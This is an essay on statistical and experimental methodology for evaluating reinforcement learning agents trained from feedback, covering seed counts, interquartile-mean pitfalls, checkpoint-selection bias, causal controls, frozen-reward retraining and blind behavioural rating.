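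Researchers disagree about how many runs the statistical method needs. Colas and colleagues found that it gave false alarms about 10 per cent of the time with five runs, and they advise against using it with fewer than 20. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found it reliable with ten. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, advise against relying on it with fewer than 100 on general benchmarks.

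These numbers conflict less than they seem to because the three groups studied different quantities. Colas and colleagues compared averages on one task. Agarwal and colleagues combined 26 Atari games, so ten runs per game gave them 260 scores. They used a stratified bootstrap, which resamples runs separately within each game so that each game keeps the same number of runs. Jordan and White's group combined 14 environments, but required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct simultaneously and used an average that includes the worst runs. A claim about one Walker task is closest to the comparison Colas and colleagues made, so the t-interval or a simple count is safer for it.

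The t-interval can fail too. Patterson and colleagues drew ten runs of a standard algorithm, DQN, on a navigation task called PuddleWorld, where they knew the true mean from other runs. Four kinds of 95 per cent interval missed it. About one run in 20 on this task goes very badly, and a sample of ten has a 60 per cent chance of including none of these, as theirs did. No formula can correct for a kind of failure that is missing from the sample. A more cautious interval did contain the true mean, but only by being so wide that detecting a difference from another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs, against 30 for the bootstrap.

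In a larger study, Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a laboratory with three, five or ten runs might have reported. Researchers at the time usually summarised results by the median score across games. By that measure, published results had ranked one algorithm above another when the larger sample suggested the reverse, and reliably detecting a 25 per cent improvement took 25 runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues also re-examined published results on six Control Suite tasks and found that most algorithms did not consistently rank above those they had been reported to beat.

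"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposes replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because it needs fewer runs to give a stable estimate. It also suggests reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one method outscores a run of another on a randomly chosen task. On the Procgen games, several published improvements had a probability of only 50 to 70 per cent, and one had a probability of 40 to 50 per cent.

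Agarwal and colleagues also recommend against significance tests, because readers tend to take "not significant" as "no difference" and "significant" as "important", but Colas and colleagues base their procedure on one. For a behaviour claim, this disagreement matters little if the paper reports the counts. A reader who sees "9 of 10 against 2 of 10" can judge the size of the effect and calculate the p-value.

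In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) object to tuning an algorithm's settings on a task and then reporting new runs with the best settings, because the error bars on those runs leave out the luck and effort involved in tuning. They propose that each algorithm choose its own settings as part of every run. To combine tasks, they convert each score into a percentile of the scores that the competing algorithms achieved. They then weight the tasks by solving a game in which one player picks an algorithm to maximise the combined score and an opponent picks tasks to minimise it. With this weighting, an algorithm can't win just because the test set contains several versions of a task that suits it, which could easily happen if the set included standing, walking and running with the same Walker.

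The point about tuning applies directly to feedback methods, because researchers often tune them with the benchmark reward, which a real user wouldn't have. The combined score is less useful here, because a claim that Walkers use both legs is about one body and one property, and averaging in results from a robot arm makes the claim vaguer.

The later *Position* paper examines how many runs a trustworthy ranking needs. Jordan and colleagues ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 environments, treated the results as the truth, and drew smaller samples from them. With 100 seeds, the average interval was 0.15 wide on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and 0.18 wide with weights from a game like the one above. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. They conclude that researchers should soften their claims about rankings, present benchmark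 results as demonstrations of what can happen, and put more effort into small experiments on how an algorithm works.

A hundred runs of the drone that learned from a person's answers would have taken about 470 hours, so that many runs is hardly practical with human teachers. But the very large numbers are for separating algorithms that perform about equally well overall. The same paper finds that well-separated algorithms need far fewer seeds. If feedback changes a Walker's gait from mostly one-legged to mostly two-legged, ten runs per method will usually show it. If a method needs a thousand runs to show an effect on gait, the effect is probably too small for anyone to notice.

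### What the interquartile mean leaves out

The interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of the scores, which is where badly behaved agents may be. Consider eight runs each of two invented methods:

| | Scores | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 920, 910, 905, 900, 895, 890, 885, 880 | 898 | 897.5 |
| Method B | 920, 910, 905, 900, 895, 890, 40, 20 | 685 | 897.5 |

Method B leaves two Walkers in eight on the ground, and its interquartile mean is the same as Method A's. The probability of improvement hardly separates them either. A random run of A beats a random run of B with probability 0.53, counting ties as half, because that measure ignores the size of a win. (Eight runs wouldn't settle the matter in any case. Fisher's test on no failures against two gives a p-value of 0.47.)

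This happens with real algorithms. Patterson and colleagues saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried, including lunar landers that flew off into space and agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately. They argue that leaving such agents out ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. In *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, one version of the method collapses on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. It ranks second by interquartile mean but fifth by median coverage of the maze because, according to the paper, the interquartile mean trims out the collapsed seeds.

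Agarwal and colleagues proposed the interquartile mean for large collections of tasks, some nearly trivial and some nearly impossible, where a few extreme scores can dominate an ordinary mean. It works well there but causes problems when people apply it to a handful of runs on one task, as *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) does with three seeds. With three runs, the middle score gets two-thirds of the weight and the other two get a sixth each, so scores of 900, 850 and 400 give 783, while their ordinary mean is 717.

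A behaviour claim is about how often something happens, so a paper that reports an interquartile mean should also report the number of failed runs and the worst score. Agarwal and colleagues provide a suitable graph, the performance profile, which plots the fraction of runs that exceed each score. In the example, Method B's curve would drop to 75 per cent at a score of 40 and stay there until 890, so the failures would be obvious.

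Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that contains a given share of all the agents an algorithm would produce. Unlike a confidence interval for the mean, a tolerance interval doesn't shrink to nothing as runs accumulate. A one-sided version based on the worst score needs no assumption about how scores are distributed. With 95 per cent confidence, at least a fraction $0.05^{1/n}$ of future runs will do at least as well as the worst of $n$ runs. That is 37 per cent for three runs, 74 per cent for ten and 90 per cent for 29. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that affects one run in 20 requires 59 runs.

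### Picking the best checkpoint

During training, the program saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and tests each on a few rollouts. Some papers report the best of these test scores. Suppose an agent's true average stays at 700 points, each test misses it by about 50 points either way, and there are 100 checkpoints. The best test score will be about 825 on average, although the agent never improved. If each test misses by about 100 points instead, the best score will be about 950.

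Averaging the five runs at each checkpoint before taking the maximum lowers the expected figure in the first case to 756. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* also smooths each run over its last eight tests before these steps, which would bring the figure to 720 or less. The paper notes that earlier work either averages the maximum of each seed, which can inflate performance, or doesn't explain its calculation. The paper's own procedure is much better but still takes a maximum.

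Reporting maximum scores can reverse a ranking. Agarwal and colleagues found that an Atari algorithm called CURL had come out ahead of an older one, DER, partly because CURL's published results were maximum scores. When DER's scores were calculated the same way, they far exceeded CURL's.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest benchmark reward is a further problem for feedback methods because it uses information that they are supposed to do without. If a person chooses by eye instead, as the drone's teacher did, that choice is part of the method, and the comparison group should have the same opportunity to choose.

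Using the final checkpoint avoids the bias but can add noise. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the returns of individual DQN runs moved by 5 to 21 points between late checkpoints, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. Scoring only the last checkpoint made the DQN results more scattered. Averaging return over the last 10 or 20 checkpoints, with the number fixed beforehand, solves both problems. For conduct, the researcher can test several late checkpoints from each run and still count the run once.

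### Equivalence tests and a finding that did not hold

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, follows much of this advice when studying agents that learn from a scripted teacher's comparisons, without a reward model. The main tests use ten seeds per condition, and Yu wrote down the decision rules before the runs.

Yu tested whether learning from comparisons gives worse results than learning from numerical rewards by comparing the new method with GRPO, an algorithm that receives the rewards themselves. An ordinary test may find no significant difference only because there were too few runs, so Yu used an equivalence test. This requires the researcher to state how large a difference would be negligible, and the methods pass only if the data rule out anything larger. Yu set the margin at 10 per cent of GRPO's improvement over a random policy.

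| Environment | Comparisons only | Numerical rewards (GRPO) | Equivalent within 10 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 1,481 ± 162 | 1,622 ± 208 | Inconclusive |
| Hopper | 1,881 ± 414 | 1,914 ± 417 | Inconclusive |
| LunarLander | 262 ± 4 | 252 ± 13 | Yes |
| Acrobot | −128 ± 94 | −129 ± 93 | Inconclusive |

None of the four differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the methods perform equally well, and Yu claims equivalence only for LunarLander. Lee and colleagues also claim equivalence when they say that PEBBLE reached the same return as agents trained on the reward, but overlapping learning curves from ten runs don't establish this without a stated margin.

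The most instructive row is Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing itself up. The averages are one point apart, but the intervals are very wide because one of the ten runs with comparisons ended below −400. In an earlier set of five seeds, the same method scored −86 ± 1, which made the task look solved. If each run has a one in ten chance of failing, all five runs will succeed 59 per cent of the time. An interquartile mean of the ten runs would also have hidden the failure.

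Yu also withdrew a claim after a larger experiment. A sweep with three seeds had suggested that learning from comparisons was the method least sensitive to its settings. The follow-up trained three methods on two environments, using ten seeds for each of nine combinations of settings, for a total of 540 runs on a single machine without a graphics processor. Yu measured each method's performance under its worst settings as a percentage of its best. On LunarLander, the figures were 89 per cent for comparisons, 86 for GRPO and 54 for PPO. On Acrobot, they were 74, 83 and 92, reversing the order. Ten seeds on LunarLander alone would still have favoured comparisons over PPO, so adding a second environment mattered as much as adding seeds.

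## Showing that the feedback caused the behaviour

If all ten Walkers end up walking on both legs, the training procedure produces that gait, but the teacher's answers may not be the reason. The agents may have picked up a hint from the simulator, the recorded data may already have contained the behaviour, or the exploration before the first question may have led to it. Testing each explanation requires a comparison group that differs from the feedback-trained agents in only one respect.

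### Clues in the environment

An environment can reveal part of a task even when the reward is hidden. The standard robot tasks, for example, end an episode when the robot falls over. Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and gives every step 1 point. A robot that falls after 50 steps collects 50 points, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 1,000. The agent therefore learns to stay up, even though no teacher gave feedback about falling. If the model instead gives every step −1 point, the agent learns to fall as soon as possible.

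When Christiano and colleagues removed the early endings, they added a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and the end of the game from the agent. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined the same method with recordings of an expert player and also blacked out the score on the screen.

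These precautions can hurt performance. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues never learned to surface, because the penalty for ending a game was smaller than the points they could earn by staying down and shooting. The comparisons also gave too little information about how much a rescued diver was worth. With the full set of comparisons, the agents scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the real score. Someone who only wanted an agent that played Seaquest well would have no reason to hide the end of the game from it.

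A researcher can instead leave the environment alone and train a second group of agents on a constant reward, to see what they learn without a teacher's feedback. This check is unnecessary for the Walker in *PEBBLE*, because its episodes last 1,000 steps whether or not it falls.

### When the recorded data are enough

Some feedback methods use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without acting during training. If the recorded behaviour is competent, the agent may do well just by copying it.

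*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* tested this on a popular collection of recorded tasks. The researchers replaced every reward in the data with zero, or with the average reward for the whole dataset, and trained agents as usual. These are some of the average scores over three seeds:

| Recorded behaviour | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
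|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium quality | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium quality | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

In the first four rows, agents with a constant reward did about as well as agents with the real one. These figures come from advantage-weighted regression, which copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. When every reward is zero, all the actions get the same weight, so the algorithm simply imitates the data.

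According to the paper, a trivial reward often gives expert performance when the data come from experts. The Half-Cheetah figures do show that the reward made no difference with expert data, since agents scored about 500 with any reward. But they don't fit the claim of expert performance very well, because that score is far below the 4,096 from medium-quality data.

The results on the random Hopper data probably also reflect how the environment ends episodes. Zero reward gave 29 points and constant reward gave 130, more than the true reward did. A Hopper episode normally ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward is a reward for staying up.

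In the mazes and the traffic task, the control did expose a loss. The maze recordings show an agent travelling to randomly chosen places, so copying them doesn't take it to any particular goal. To decide which tasks could test a learned reward, the researchers calculated

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{score with true reward} - \text{best uninformed score}}{\text{score with true reward} - \text{worst uninformed score}}$$

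where the uninformed scores are those for constant reward, zero reward and a random policy, and a negative result counts as zero. The loss was 87 per cent for the small maze, 86 for the medium maze and 58 for merging traffic. They set the threshold at 20 per cent and also kept a Half-Cheetah task with random data, which just reached it, and a kitchen task. The kitchen task is a doubtful choice on the printed figures, because the score is 0.3 with the true reward and 0.3 with zero. Rounding may hide a difference.

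This control changes how strong the later results look as evidence. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an agent given the true reward scores 100, agents given rewards learned from comparisons scored 103 on the medium-quality Half-Cheetah data and 93.5 in the small maze. With a constant reward, agents scored 97 on the Half-Cheetah data and 13 in the maze. The maze result is therefore much better evidence that the comparisons taught the agent something, even though its score is lower.

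*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that offline agents can do well even when training reverses the sign of every reward. This happens because offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions missing from the data, which gives the agent an incentive to stay close to the behaviour in the data. If that behaviour is mostly good, staying close to it is enough to do well.

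The kitchen robots in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* did similarly well with very different learned rewards, possibly because some of their return came from the recordings rather than the rewards. Comparing them with a group trained with a constant reward would show how much.

Another way to rule out the data as the cause is to teach opposite behaviours from the same recordings. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* did this with 1,000 random 200-step rollouts of a cart and pole. In the recordings, the pole was swinging clockwise and in view for 71 steps on average, and anticlockwise for 72. Agents trained on preferences for clockwise swinging did it for 128 steps, and agents trained on the opposite preferences swung anticlockwise for 190. Because the recordings were the same, they can't explain the difference in direction.

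### Exploration and the learning algorithm

PEBBLE differs from Christiano's method in several ways, any of which could improve an agent's behaviour. Its agent first explores for 10,000 steps, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The agent then learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), which can reuse old experience. PEBBLE also chooses pairs of clips by a different rule.

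In Lee and colleagues' component tests on the Quadruped, the initial exploration improved performance beyond what recalculating old rewards achieved. Their rebuilt version of Christiano's method also did better on the Quadruped and the Walker when they added the exploration phase to it. Part of PEBBLE's lead in the main experiment therefore came from exploration that the older method could have used too. The extra comparisons that Lee and colleagues gave the older method don't make up for the missing exploration.

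*B-Pref* made the comparison fairer. It gave every method, including the agents trained directly on the benchmark reward, the same exploration phase and the same rule for choosing pairs, and tuned each method's settings separately for each environment. PEBBLE still came out ahead in most environments, with its largest leads on the robot-arm tasks. This is good evidence that PEBBLE makes better use of answers, although SAC and the recalculation of old rewards probably account for much of the advantage.

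The learning algorithm can matter a great deal. Ibarz and colleagues compared their own agents, trained on comparisons with a version of DQN, with those in Christiano's paper, which used a different algorithm:

| Game | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | Christiano's agents, 5,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 13,000 |

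The number of comparisons differs a little, but that can't explain why each set of agents won two of these games by a wide margin. A researcher who changed both the algorithm and the type of feedback could easily credit the wrong change.

In all these experiments, every agent in the feedback groups had a teacher whose answers carried information about the desired behaviour. A researcher can test what that information contributes by choosing the answers at random and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The agent still explores, asks the same number of questions and refits its reward model on schedule. The scripted teacher in *B-Pref* already answers at random when its $\beta$ setting is 0, so this control needs no new software and no human time. With a fixed set of human answers, the researcher can shuffle them among the pairs instead.

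Methods that add a learned reward to a written one need this control too. Nayak and colleagues, who trained the off-road robot, calculate the reward at each step as

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{environment}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{learned}}$$

Their comparison with a policy trained on the task reward alone amounts to setting $\lambda$ to 0. This removes the feedback, but it also removes every other effect of having a second reward term. A second term might help just by rewarding the agent at more steps, whatever the person preferred. Training another policy with the same $\lambda$ and a reward model fitted to shuffled answers would separate these effects. Their reward model also learns from the reasons people give for their choices, so showing that the reasons helped would require another comparison group whose reward model learns from the choices alone.

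*CoRe* (2026) searches for a written reward before training, keeps updating it, and adds a correction learned from a vision-language model's comparisons. It keeps PEBBLE's learning algorithm but drops the initial exploration. If an agent trained this way behaves better than one trained with PEBBLE, the written reward alone could explain the difference. Training agents with the same written reward but no correction would test this.

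### The missing Walker comparisons

A Walker trained by a teacher who answers at random would probably not walk at all. That would show that the real answers taught the Walker to walk, but not that they taught it to use both legs.

In the published comparison, the two-legged Walker differed from the one-legged one in more than its human feedback. It also had PEBBLE's exploration phase, a learned reward, and teachers who wanted that gait. Several further groups would help to identify which difference mattered:

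| Missing group | Explanation it would test |
|---|---|
| Benchmark reward, after the same exploration phase | Exploration leads to a two-legged gait |
| 200 scripted comparisons based on the benchmark reward | An imperfectly learned reward happens to miss the loophole |
| 200 human comparisons that favour a one-legged gait | PEBBLE's Walkers use both legs whatever the teacher wants |
| 200 human comparisons, with instructions that mention only speed and balance | People favour a two-legged gait without being asked to |
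| A written reward with a term for gait, given equal human effort | An engineer who paid attention to the legs would do as well |

The last group matters most for the claim that human feedback has an advantage over written rewards. The benchmark reward was not designed to describe a natural gait, so beating it on gait is easy. People spent at most an hour giving feedback, so a fair comparison would give an engineer an hour to improve the reward.

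That hour should include time to watch the agent. PEBBLE's teacher sees clips throughout training and can mark down hopping when it appears, so the engineer should also be able to see the Walker hop and revise the reward. A first attempt might deduct points whenever one foot has carried all the weight for more than a second. The Walker might then tap the idle foot once a second, which the engineer would also have to fix. If the hour ran out before the engineer had closed the loopholes, the case for feedback would be much stronger. If one extra line of code were enough, feedback would still be a convenient way to correct the gait, but the comparison would no longer show that feedback produces a better gait.

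An engineer could also keep the benchmark reward and use the comparisons to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes such a method, which matched or beat learning a reward from scratch in all four of its test environments, within the numbers of comparisons tested. The method relies on rollouts from an existing reference policy, and the researchers gave the from-scratch method some of those rollouts to make it a stronger baseline. They also tested their two main ideas separately. They ran their way of choosing comparisons with the usual fitting rule, and their fitting rule with other ways of choosing comparisons, which makes it fairly clear where the improvement came from.

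### Retraining on a frozen reward

Papers on feedback methods often also claim that the learned reward captures what the teacher wanted. The agent's good behaviour is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the agent and the reward model change together. Most of the clips the teacher judges come from whatever the agent is doing at the time, so the reward model can be accurate about those situations and badly wrong about situations the agent may never encounter.

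The retraining test checks for this in three steps:

1. Freeze the learned reward at the end of training.
2. Train a new policy on it, starting from a random network.
3. Compare the new policy's behaviour with the original's, using a measure that doesn't depend on the learned reward.

Ibarz and colleagues ran an early version of this test on nine Atari games with a scripted teacher. For each game, they took the learned reward from their most successful run and trained a new agent on it. None of the new agents did significantly better than the originals, although they had a finished reward from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. Using the reward from the most successful run should, if anything, have helped the new agents.

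The reward curves for these three games show the learned reward rising sharply during training while the game score collapsed, so the new agents had found loopholes in the reward. During the original training, a loophole didn't last long, because clips of the agent exploiting it soon reached the teacher, who marked them down. This is another reason to continue feedback throughout training, but it also means that the original agents' good scores depended on continuing correction as well as on the final reward.

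McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the problem in more detail. They always trained Half-Cheetahs on 2,000 comparisons from a scripted teacher, but varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of questions, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times, then trained five new policies on each frozen reward.

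More training improved the original agents and made the retrained ones worse. A researcher who looked only at the original agents would have chosen the longest training and ended up with the least reusable rewards. (Each setting had 50 retrained policies but only ten rewards, so it counts as a sample of ten for a claim about rewards.)

McKinney and colleagues think the choice of clips explains this. An agent that trains for a long time between questions soon runs well, so nearly all of its clips show good running. The reward model then learns little about the stage between flailing and running, which every new agent has to get through. In one training run of only 1 million steps, the clips covered poor, middling and good behaviour more evenly. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the mix of clips while keeping everything else the same.

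However, longer training didn't harm the retrained agents in a 10 by 10 grid where the agent had to reach a corner. The learned rewards still moved further from the true reward after 400,000 steps, according to a standard measure of the distance between reward functions. A reward can therefore become less accurate overall and still be good enough to train a new agent on a simple task.

A second grid, with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, showed how much the design of the reward model can matter. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons contained little information about it. As a result, a single neural network sometimes gave cells there a very high reward by accident. Some retrained agents then got almost no true reward, while others did much better than the originals. When McKinney and colleagues averaged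 the rewards from five networks, every retrained agent did at least as well as its original.

Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different mistakes. If five networks have independent errors of the same typical size, the error of their average is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, so a false peak is less likely to exceed the real rewards. Averaging had almost no effect on the original agents, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the benefit. McKinney and colleagues warn that averaging may not solve the problem on larger tasks.

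Other retraining results are more encouraging. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) retrained agents on rewards from PEBBLE and from its own variant. On the Walker, retrained agents usually did only slightly worse than the originals. On the Quadruped, agents retrained on PEBBLE's rewards did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of comparisons.

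*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* retrained policies on its corrected rewards with three seeds in each of three environments: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The new policies were close to the best achievable in all three. When the researchers trained for longer than they had while learning the corrections, the pandemic policies improved and the traffic policies held up, but the insulin policies eventually got worse. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the original. This is sensible advice, but it means the insulin reward leads to good treatment only up to a certain amount of training.

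The original policy can still be good if the retraining test fails. Someone who only needs a Half-Cheetah that runs in this simulator can keep the policy and discard the reward. The feedback may also have caused the good running by correcting the agent at the right moments. But the failed test refutes the claim that the learned reward captured the intended behaviour, because a new agent trained on the same reward did something else. McKinney and colleagues would describe such a method as learning a policy from preferences, with the reward as a training aid.

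Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should check that the new agents pursued the learned reward. New agents sometimes fail because of an unlucky seed or poor exploration. If an agent behaves badly but earns a high return under the learned reward, the reward is at fault, as in the three Atari games. If that return is also low, the agent may have failed to learn. Training the same number of new agents on the benchmark reward shows how often agents fail to learn.

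A pass also has limits, because most of these studies measured success with the benchmark reward. The slight loss among retrained Walkers therefore doesn't show whether they walked on two legs. To test the two-legged gait, the researcher would freeze the reward learned from the 200 human comparisons, train ten new Walkers on it and count how many use both legs, which would take no more of the teacher's time. If most did, the reward would evidently contain something about gait that a new agent can learn from. If most hopped, the original Walker's gait would have depended on how its own training happened to go.

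## Measuring the behaviour itself

A researcher can test a claim about how a Walker uses its legs by measuring its leg use directly. The simulator's state shows which foot is on the ground at every step, so counting foot contacts takes a few lines of code. For qualities that are harder to define, such as elegance, people can judge rollouts without knowing which method produced them. None of the seven recent feedback papers compared earlier uses either method for its main results, but researchers working with Minecraft agents and robots have used both.

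### Turning "walks naturally" into numbers

Let $L$ be the number of steps in which only the left foot touches the ground, and $R$ the same for the right. Then

$$\text{leg balance} = \frac{\min(L, R)}{L + R}$$

A Walker that hops on one leg scores 0, and one that uses both legs equally scores 0.5. A rollout with 310 steps on the left foot alone and 390 on the right alone has a balance of 310/700, or 0.44.

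This number would miss some odd gaits. A Walker that hops on its left leg for half the episode and on its right for the other half also scores 0.5. A usable definition of a natural walk therefore needs several quantities, perhaps these:

| Quantity | Threshold for a good rollout | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Leg balance | At least 0.4 | Hopping on one leg |
| Changes of supporting foot | At least one per metre | Hopping on each leg in turn |
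| Falls | None | Tumbling forwards |
| Speed | The minimum in the benchmark reward | Marching on the spot |
| Motor energy per metre | None, but reported | Hidden strain |

The thresholds here are examples. A researcher could set real ones by watching pilot runs, but has to fix them before the main runs, because it is usually possible to find a threshold afterwards that favours the new method. The table includes energy as a side effect because readers should know if feedback gives the Walker a nicer gait that uses twice the energy.

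Even simple definitions of success need to be written down. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes three of its authors watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. The paper recommends that the person who designed the task write the criteria and somebody else apply them, since a second person is more likely to notice what the criteria leave out.

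They also recommend answering a list of yes-or-no questions about each rollout. One of their pancake-flipping policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but the answers showed that it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It had trouble only with lifting the pancake afterwards.

Automatic measures can mislead when the behaviour they describe never happens. The same researchers wanted a robot to push a bowl without touching the table, so they required the gripper to be above a certain height whenever it touched something. A program scored each rollout by how far it was from breaking this rule. Rollouts scored around 0 when the robot touched the bowl and around 80 when it missed the bowl altogether, so the policy that missed most often had the best scores. A measure of good conduct needs to be paired with a measure of task success, because otherwise an agent that does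 nothing will look the best behaved.

### Counting backflips

Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, counted a behaviour that earlier work had only filmed. They taught the Hopper to copy a video of a backflip. A person watched 0.3-second clips of the video and of the agent, and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. They compared this method with Christiano's, using 350 human answers for each, and with an agent trained on Christiano's hand-written backflip reward:

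| Training | Maximum backflip reward | Backflips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 19,860 | 2 |
| Christiano's method | 2,064 | 1 |
| Similarity ratings | 3,365 | 2 |

Counting flips is useful because the reward is a poor measure of how many flips an agent performs. The agent trained on the written reward scored almost six times as high as the one trained on similarity ratings, yet both flipped twice. The reward also depends on rotation speed and height, which may explain the gap.

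The problem with "maximum" is that the counts come from the episode in which each agent earned its highest reward, and the paper doesn't report how many episodes or training runs there were, or how much they varied. It describes its result as significantly better than that of Christiano's method, but the evidence on flips is one extra flip in one selected episode.

Counting the flips in every test episode from every run would have fixed this. Counting the Hopper's upright landings would also have been useful, since a robot that flips twice and crashes has the same flip count as one that flips twice and lands.

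### Blind rating in Minecraft

The largest blind ratings of agents of this kind come from BASALT, a pair of competitions held in Minecraft in 2021 and 2022. The organisers chose four tasks with rewards that are hard to write: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen animals in a village, and build a house in the village's style. Teams could use any method.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the competition judged agents. A contractor watched two agents attempt the same task from the same starting point in the same world, then chose the better one. The organisers collected thousands of these choices and turned them into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to the one used in chess. They also awarded a separate prize for the most human-like agent, using the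 same method but asking a different question.

The 2022 competition used a larger and more varied group of judges. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports 3,049 valid answers from 65 crowd workers, and the busiest worker gave about a tenth of them. Each worker had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and justify every choice in writing. The organisers read the justifications and threw out 417 answers, about one in eight, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text.

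The evaluation also included videos of two skilled human players and of an agent that acted at random. These comparisons are useful because a TrueSkill score only ranks an agent against the others in the group, so a high score alone doesn't show that an agent plays Minecraft well. The winning team scored 0.73, well above the random agent's −1.35 but well below the two humans' 2.43 and 2.17.

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which released these ratings, describes the form the workers filled in. The form called the agents "Left Player" and "Right Player" and asked which was better overall, along with several specific questions. In the village tasks, for example, it asked about harm to villagers. The answers show faults that a count of waterfalls would have missed. The overall winner made waterfalls about as reliably as the humans did, but chose worse places for them and took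 worse pictures.

Researchers can also use the specific questions to check the judges. The random agent should do badly on everything except harm, because it rarely does anything that could hurt anyone. If it does well on the other questions, the judges may not have been paying attention. For the Walker, a researcher could include an agent known to hop on one leg for the same purpose.

Blind rating is noisy when agents are similar. In 2021, judges declared a draw in 80 per cent of comparisons, and Shah and colleagues thought repeating the evaluation might well change the order of the top three teams. In 2022, draws fell to between 28 and 44 per cent, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also switched from a few contractors to crowd workers, so the new judges may account for some of the drop.

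BASALT is a good example of how to judge behaviour, but it can't show whether a feedback method caused that behaviour. The 2021 and 2022 winners both combined learned parts with hand-written rules. Each team also submitted only one trained agent per task. The organisers retrained the leading teams' agents, and in 2021 they checked that the new agents behaved like the originals. That check would probably catch an agent that succeeded only by luck, but a second run is not enough to estimate how often a method works.

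A reward model's accuracy is only indirect evidence that training on it improves behaviour. One team's reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time on all four tasks, but training on that reward didn't visibly improve the agents, so the team left it out. The preferences came from a rule that always ranked human play above the agent's and the agent's above random play. A model can learn to tell these three kinds of play apart without learning much about the tasks.

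### Blind trials with real robots

An evaluator who sets up each test and knows which method produced the policy can bias how the test is run as well as how it is judged. If they expect the policy to do well, they might place an object slightly more conveniently or wait a little longer before stopping a failed attempt.

Toyota Research Institute designed its trials for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) to prevent this. The study compared robot policies that had first learned from a large collection of tasks with policies that had learned only the task at hand. All of them learned from demonstrations, but the evaluation would work equally well for feedback methods:

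1. The evaluator arranges the scene to match a picture overlaid on the live camera image.
2. Each policy attempts the task once from that arrangement, in random order. The evaluator doesn't know which policy is running.
3. The evaluator answers yes-or-no questions about each stage of the task and each kind of mistake.
4. When every policy has had its turn, the evaluator moves on to a new arrangement.

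The researchers did this 50 times per policy for each task and test condition. They ran the policies close together so that a change in the lighting would affect all of them. This matters because changes in the surroundings can affect a policy's success rate. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* reports that a shirt-folding policy fell from 13 successes in 20 attempts to none in 8 after somebody reorganised the laboratory.

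A separate group rechecked about 27 per cent of the rollouts. They disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3 per cent of cases and with the answers to the detailed questions in 6.3 per cent. In a set of 50 rollouts, 2.3 per cent is about one, so such errors couldn't explain a large difference between policies.

The detailed questions also made the comparison more sensitive. Of five difficult new tasks, the broadly trained policies had a significantly higher success rate on two, but completed significantly more of the task on four.

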